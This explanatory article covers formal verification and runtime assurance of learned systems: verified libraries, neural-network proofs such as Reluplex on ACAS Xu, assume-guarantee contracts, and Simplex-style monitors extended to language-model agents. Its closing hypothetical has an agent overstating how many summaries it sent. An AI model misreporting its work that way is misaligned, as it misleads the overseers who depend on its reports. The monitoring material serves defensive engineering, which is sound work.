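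The Ukrainian news site РБК-Украина reports in *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* that the proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a test program calls into a library. One of the bugs Claude found along the way is in an image decoder and appears only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, conditions that are unlikely to occur in ordinary tests.

The proofs apply to single-threaded programs for RISC-V processors, with all their library code included in one file, running in a model of Linux. They may not cover an application that calls the same functions in a different order or from several threads at once. The proofs establish only the properties in each specification. For example, an image library that turned every picture into a black square could still be proved never to crash.

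Google DeepMind proved a stronger kind of property for the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app. Its agents wrote 5.3 million lines of proof that the compiled library does what its specification requires, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*. The team spent most of its effort on the specifications and concluded that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". The proof covers only the library, so it would not reveal code elsewhere in the app that copied messages before encryption.

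An experiment on logic bugs, in which software breaks a rule it is supposed to follow, gives some idea of how much a specification helps in finding bugs. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that these rules are often only implicit in the code. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws in macOS, Linux* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 found 8 of 21 known bugs when it had to infer the rules and argue informally that the code obeyed them, and all 21 when the researchers supplied the rule. Part of the improvement comes from the hint, because the supplied rule was always the one the bug broke, while a real specification contains many rules, most of which the code obeys.

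Verifiers can have bugs too. The same project found a previously unknown flaw in Linux's eBPF verifier, which decides whether small programs are safe to run inside the operating system's core.

Much of the software around a handoff is conventional code, including schema checks, guards and the scripts that pass records between agents. A developer could therefore prove that an email program never sends a summary unless the approval system contains an entry for that version, although this would not prove that the reviewer had read the summary.

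### ACAS Xu and the Reluplex solver

A neural network is also a precisely defined calculation, but its weights do not correspond to rules that a person can read. One of the first realistic neural network systems that researchers verified was a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype consists of 45 networks, each with 300 nodes. It uses the speeds and courses of the aircraft and an intruder to either advise a turn or report that the aircraft is clear of conflict.

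*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved several properties of these networks. For example, a network always outputs "clear of conflict" if the intruder is far enough away, and never outputs it if the intruder is close enough and on a collision course.

The networks use ReLU nodes, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A much smaller example network has one input x, two hidden nodes a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x), and the output y = a + b. To prove that y never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1, a solver searches for a counterexample, an x in that range with y > 1. If x is 0 or more, then b = 0 and y = x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, then a = 0 and y = −x, which is also at most 1. Neither case contains a counterexample, so the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range.

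Within each case, the network is a set of linear equations, which the simplex method, a standard algorithm, handles efficiently. But each node can be active or inactive, so 300 nodes allow 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids listing them all by letting nodes temporarily break the ReLU rule while it searches, correcting them one at a time, and splitting a node into two cases only when necessary. Many nodes turn out not to matter for the property being checked.

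Katz and colleagues also showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so they expected checking some networks to take impractically long. Even for ACAS Xu, checks took from seconds to days, and some did not finish.

### How large the networks can be

Verification tools have improved a great deal since then. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a contest in which tools had about two minutes for each ACAS Xu property. These are some of the networks in the contest:

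| Network | Parameters | What the tools had to prove |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Correct advisories over ranges of positions and speeds |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label stays the same if each pixel changes by at most 1/255 of its range |
| Image classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5–3.8 million | The label stays the same under small changes to the image |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same when between one and all of the pixels change slightly |

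The table lists what the organisers set, and the tools did not necessarily solve every problem involving each network. The number of parameters is only a rough guide to difficulty, which also depends on how much of the input can change and on the kind of network. Changing one pixel of an image leaves far fewer possibilities to check than changing all of them. Transformers, the design behind language models, contain calculations that are harder to bound than ReLU nodes, so the organisers used two very small transformers, which labelled only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly.

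Because wrongly reporting a proof is worse than giving no answer, the scoring awarded 10 points for a correct result and deducted 150 for an incorrect one. One set of problems contained hidden counterexamples, so any tool that reported a proof there probably had a bug.

All these properties concern a network by itself. Proving that an aircraft or a car stays safe also requires a model of how it moves and how its new position changes the network's next input. The networks in such proofs are much smaller. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, applied four tools to 12 such systems, and none of the controllers had more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. One problem, docking a spacecraft, remained unsolved for another year, although its controller was fairly simple. Its safety rule ties the permitted speed to the distance from the target, and the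 tools could not bound that relationship precisely enough.

Their aircraft example shows that a guarantee can depend on how the recipient of an advisory responds. An aircraft is about 130 feet above an intruder and descending, and the network advises the pilot once a second. The tools had to prove that the two aircraft stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds. Each advisory allows a range of accelerations. For a pilot who always chooses the middle of that range, two tools proved safety at initial descent rates of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second and found violations at 25.5 and 28.5. For a pilot who always makes the permitted choice that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder, they could prove safety only at 19.5 and found violations at the three faster rates.

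Training can make a controller easier to verify. In a navigation task, the tool CORA took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary controller, but 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on ranges of positions instead of single points. Another tool could verify only the controller trained on ranges.

### Why nobody can fully specify a pedestrian

For ACAS Xu, "close" and "on a collision course" can be defined by distances and angles. No comparable formula determines from an image's pixel values whether it shows a pedestrian, which is why developers train a network to approximate one. People recognise pedestrians in wheelchairs, under umbrellas and half hidden by parked cars, but a list of such cases is never complete.

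They instead specify a narrower property, that no slightly altered copy of a photograph with a known label may get a different label. A proof of this covers an enormous number of images, but all of them look almost identical to the original. It would not cover the same person seen from the side or pushing a bicycle, as the woman in Tempe was. Proofs for a thousand photographs establish the network's behaviour only near those photographs, so developers still have to test it on other scenes.

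Object detection is even harder to verify, because the network must locate objects as well as label them. The detection network in the 2025 competition took images of only 52 by 52 pixels, and its developers had replaced the main part of the original network with a much smaller one. The property to verify was that at least one predicted box still identified the same object after a small change to the image.

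### Why language-model planners are mostly tested

Planners and free-text handoffs are hard to verify both because the models are very large and because their most important requirements concern meaning. Even the small model that AgentAsk uses to question messages between agents has 4 billion parameters, more than 50,000 times as many as the vision transformers in the competition. A larger verifier still couldn't prove that "the summary preserves every requirement that matters" until somebody defined mathematically what counts as a requirement and as preserving it.

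One set of problems in the competition was about language, and it illustrates where current proofs begin. A language model first converts a sentence into a list of numbers. A separate network with about 4,000 parameters then classifies it, for example as a question about whether the user is talking to a robot. The developers generated several rewordings of each sentence and drew the smallest box that contained all their numerical versions. A proof must show that the small network classifies every point in the box correctly, but it does not cover the language model. Another rewording could fall outside the box, and many points inside it may not correspond to any sentence.

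Tests give weaker evidence, but developers can quantify it. If 3,000 independent test handoffs that resemble real use produce no failures, developers can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. A system with 10,000 handoffs a day could still average up to about ten failures a day. The result also applies only to the pair of models tested. In Chen's compaction experiment, GLM broke the policy far more often with DeepSeek's summaries than with its own.

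Developers can rely less on such tests by having the language model produce something that a program can check, such as a symbolic plan or a request to a guard. The program can then reject an invalid plan or a forbidden action. But the translation from the user's words into the formal goal remains unproved. If the user asks for "the carrots" and the planner writes a goal about one carrot, the checker will approve a plan that leaves the others on the table.

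### Assume-guarantee reasoning

A system made of verified components is not necessarily verified, because each proof relies on assumptions that the other components must satisfy. A component contract states these assumptions and what the component guarantees if they hold. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends using contracts to verify each component separately, then checking that one component's guarantees satisfy the next one's assumptions. It argues that a faithful model of an entire system with learned parts is generally too complex to build and verify.

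Write ⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩ for "whenever A holds, component M guarantees G". The basic assume-guarantee rule is

if ⟨W⟩ perception ⟨E⟩ and ⟨E⟩ controller ⟨S⟩, then ⟨W⟩ perception and controller together ⟨S⟩.

In a car, W could be "daylight and no heavy rain", E "the estimated distance to the car ahead is off by less than 0.5 metres", and S "no collision". The rule is valid as long as E means the same thing in both contracts.

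Suppose engineers have proved the controller safe if the distance error always stays below 0.5 metres. Tests show that perception meets this limit in 99.9 per cent of frames. That sounds like a match, but "always" and "in 99.9 per cent of frames" are different statements, so the rule does not apply. At ten frames a second, there are 36,000 frames in an hour, and the expected number of violations is

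36,000 × 0.001 = 36.

Not every violation causes a crash, because the controller may cope with a bad frame, but its proof doesn't guarantee that it will. If engineers wanted at most a 1-in-1,000 chance of any violation in an hour, a rate of one violation per 36 million frames would be enough, whatever the pattern of errors. That is 1/36,000 of the measured rate.

### Why correlated errors matter

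The danger posed by an average of 36 violations an hour depends on how they are distributed. If errors were independent, two consecutive bad frames would occur about once in 28 hours of driving, and ten in a row practically never. A controller that smooths its input over several frames might then be safe in practice.

Real perception errors tend to persist, because consecutive frames show nearly the same scene. If bad frames always came in runs of ten, there would still be an average of 36 bad frames an hour, but they would occur in 3.6 runs, each leaving the controller without a reliable distance for one second. A car moving at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 14 metres in that time.

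Errors can also cluster in particular conditions. Suppose it rains during 1 per cent of driving time, and perception violates the limit in 10 per cent of frames in the rain and never otherwise. Perception still meets the limit in 99.9 per cent of frames overall. But an hour of rain contains 3,600 violations, so the average is badly misleading about the conditions where an accurate distance matters most.

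The same problem limits what a second sensor can add. If two independent systems each violate the limit in 0.1 per cent of frames, both do so together in one frame in a million, or about 0.04 times an hour. If the same rain blinds both, they may fail together up to 36 times an hour. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that such correlated faults are common in learned components and that extra copies offer little protection. It recommends using different algorithms or kinds of sensor instead.

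Engineers could prove the controller safe under a weaker assumption, for example that at most two consecutive frames are bad. The perception component would then have to guarantee a limit on how many frames in a row it gets wrong, which a per-frame success rate does not provide.

### Contracts that hold while the system fails

A contract can hold during a run that ends in a crash. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned components, defines a contract as a pair of an assumption A and a guarantee G. A run τ satisfies the contract if

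τ ⊨ (A ⇒ G),

which is logical notation for "if A holds in this run, so does G". If the distance error reaches 3 metres and the car crashes, A is false, so the controller has satisfied its contract. Testers could record a 100 per cent success rate for the controller and still have a car that crashes. They also need to measure how often the assumption holds. ScenicProver can express this as a probability, by adding up the probabilities of all the runs in which a given contract holds.

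Two contracts can also match in form but differ in meaning. Perception may measure distance from a camera behind the windscreen, while the controller's proof is based on distance from the front bumper. If the camera sits 1.5 metres behind the bumper, the controller receives a value 1.5 metres too large even when perception is perfectly accurate. The field has the same name and unit on both sides, so a schema check would accept it. This is why *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* treats interfaces as something to verify in their own right.

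The interface also includes timing. One of Sasaki and colleagues' problems is a controller that balances a pendulum and updates its output every 0.05 seconds. Three tools proved that it met its specification, but the fourth, immrax, modelled the controller as updating continuously and found that it failed. The network, pendulum and specification were the same, so a proof based on one kind of timing may not apply to a system that uses the other.

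Contracts can also depend on each other in a circle. Perception may be accurate only while the car stays in its lane, and the controller may keep the car in its lane only while perception is accurate. Both contracts can hold even when the car has left its lane and perception is wrong, so they don't prove that the car will stay in its lane. Engineers can break the circle by starting with a car in its lane and proving that each accurate frame keeps it there for the next tenth of a second, when perception will again be accurate. After one bad frame, the proof no longer guarantees accurate perception or lane keeping.

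In Sasaki and colleagues' example of adaptive cruise control, all four tools proved that a small neural controller keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car ahead slows down. The example leaves out perception and gives the controller the exact distance, so the proof would need a further contract before it could apply to a car with a camera.

### Contracts for learned perception

Developers can avoid defining "pedestrian" or "lane" by specifying only what the controller needs. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes this approach, called a perception contract. Let h(x, e) be the value that perception reports when the car's true state is x and the environment, such as the lighting, is e. A contract M assigns to each state a set of acceptable values. For the distance example, with d(x) as the true distance,

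M(x) = all values between d(x) − 0.5 and d(x) + 0.5 metres.

The contract has two parts. First, perception must report a value in M(x) for every state x in a safe region R and every environment in a stated range. Second, the controller must keep the car inside R whichever of those values it receives. Engineers can often prove the second part with conventional methods, because it involves only the controller, the car's movement and a set of numbers, and no images.

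Researchers have built such contracts from data for lane keeping and automatic landing. But data can support the first part only for conditions like those in the sample. If the sample has no images taken in fog, the contract should exclude fog, and another component has to detect it.

The error that the contract permits is a compromise. If it is 2 metres rather than 10 centimetres, perception will violate the contract less often, but the controller has to keep a larger gap and will be harder to prove safe, perhaps impossible in dense traffic.

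A contract also applies to a particular version of a component. *Bounded Coupled AI Learning Dynamics in Tri-Hierarchical Drone Swarms* (2026) considers drones that keep learning while they operate, and requires their contracts to hold throughout that learning. A car maker that retrains its perception network every month has to recheck the contract after each retraining, even if average accuracy has improved.

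### Switching to a simpler controller

Developers cannot prove that an assumption will always hold, but they can check it while the system runs, which is called runtime assurance. A monitor does not have the true distance, so it cannot directly check whether the distance error is below 0.5 metres. It can compare the camera with a radar, or detect that an object has apparently jumped 5 metres in a tenth of a second.

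The monitor then needs a safe controller to switch to. In the Simplex architecture (unrelated to the simplex method in Reluplex), a high-performance controller without safety guarantees normally runs the system, and a monitor switches to a simple, verified controller when the system approaches danger. Engineers first used this design to try out new controllers on critical equipment. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies it to deep learning and points out that engineers must design the switching rule separately for each use.

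Suppose a learned controller is driving at 15 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle, and the verified controller can only brake, at 5 metres per second squared. Braking takes 15² ÷ (2 × 5) = 22.5 metres. The brakes respond after 0.3 seconds, which adds 4.5 metres. The monitor checks ten times a second, which can add another 1.5 metres, and the measured distance may be 0.5 metres too large. The monitor therefore has to switch to the verified controller when the measured distance falls below 29 metres.

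The learned controller can never drive closer than that at this speed, even if it could do so safely. A better fallback would allow it more freedom. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, address this limit for mobile robots that follow a path. They give the monitor several verified controllers and calculate the region from which those controllers can bring the robot back to its path in the current situation. In their tests, the system stayed safe under injected faults and protected the robot from the mistakes of a controller trained by imitation.

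A system with several fallback controllers can also become unstable when it switches between them, even if each controller keeps it stable alone, because one may push the system into a state that another handles badly. Jäger and colleagues treat the fallback controllers and the switches between them as one system, and work out which switches are safe.

### The switch as a handoff

The switch passes control and information about the current situation from one component to another, so it can fail like any other handoff. The monitor may receive correct information too late. In the braking example, suppose perception reports that the obstacle is 40 metres away until it is only 25 metres away, then corrects itself. The monitor switches at once, but the car travels 4.5 metres before the brakes respond. It then needs 22.5 metres to stop and has only 20.5, so it hits the obstacle at about 4.5 metres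 per second. The monitor and the verified controller both worked as specified, but the assumption about perception failed, and the monitor depended on the same perception as the learned controller.

The receiver may also be unprepared, like Uber's human operator in Tempe, who was alerted just before the impact. The system may choose the wrong fallback, as Cruise's software did when it pulled over with a pedestrian under the car. Two components that can both command the brakes, such as Uber's software and Volvo's emergency braking, need a priority rule.

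Unnecessary switches also cause problems. A car that brakes hard for a false alarm can be hit from behind, and operators may raise the threshold or turn the monitor off. An earlier design, Neural Simplex, reduces unnecessary switches by letting the safe controller pass limited information back to the learned one. *Synergistic Simplex* extends this cooperation to perception. This adds another handoff, and if an error in the learned component can reach the safe one, the two no longer fail independently.

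Switching back also needs a rule. If the monitor returns control as soon as the measured distance exceeds 29 metres, the learned controller may immediately accelerate and trigger another switch. Engineers usually require a wider margin for returning to the learned controller than for leaving it, or a minimum time under the safe controller. Jäger and colleagues note a related problem with safety filters, which correct each command instead of replacing the controller. These filters can chatter, meaning that their corrections alternate rapidly.

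*GURU* (2026) applies the Simplex pattern to teams of language-model agents in engineering and operations. The agents propose actions, and a rules engine determines when to hand over to a validated program, such as one that calculates a spacecraft's path. This works where a validated program exists for the task. For an agent that sends emails, the obvious fallback is to stop and ask a person, because waiting is usually safe. An aircraft's fallback must be able to fly it, since the aircraft cannot stop in flight.

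Even stopping an agent partway through its work requires a good handoff record. Suppose an agent has sent 40 of 100 approved summaries when the rules engine stops it and starts a simple script to finish the job. If the script receives only the original list, 40 clients get their summary twice. If it receives the agent's statement that 45 have gone out, five clients get nothing. The script may be provably correct for any list it receives, but it needs the mail server's log to determine which summaries are still unsent.
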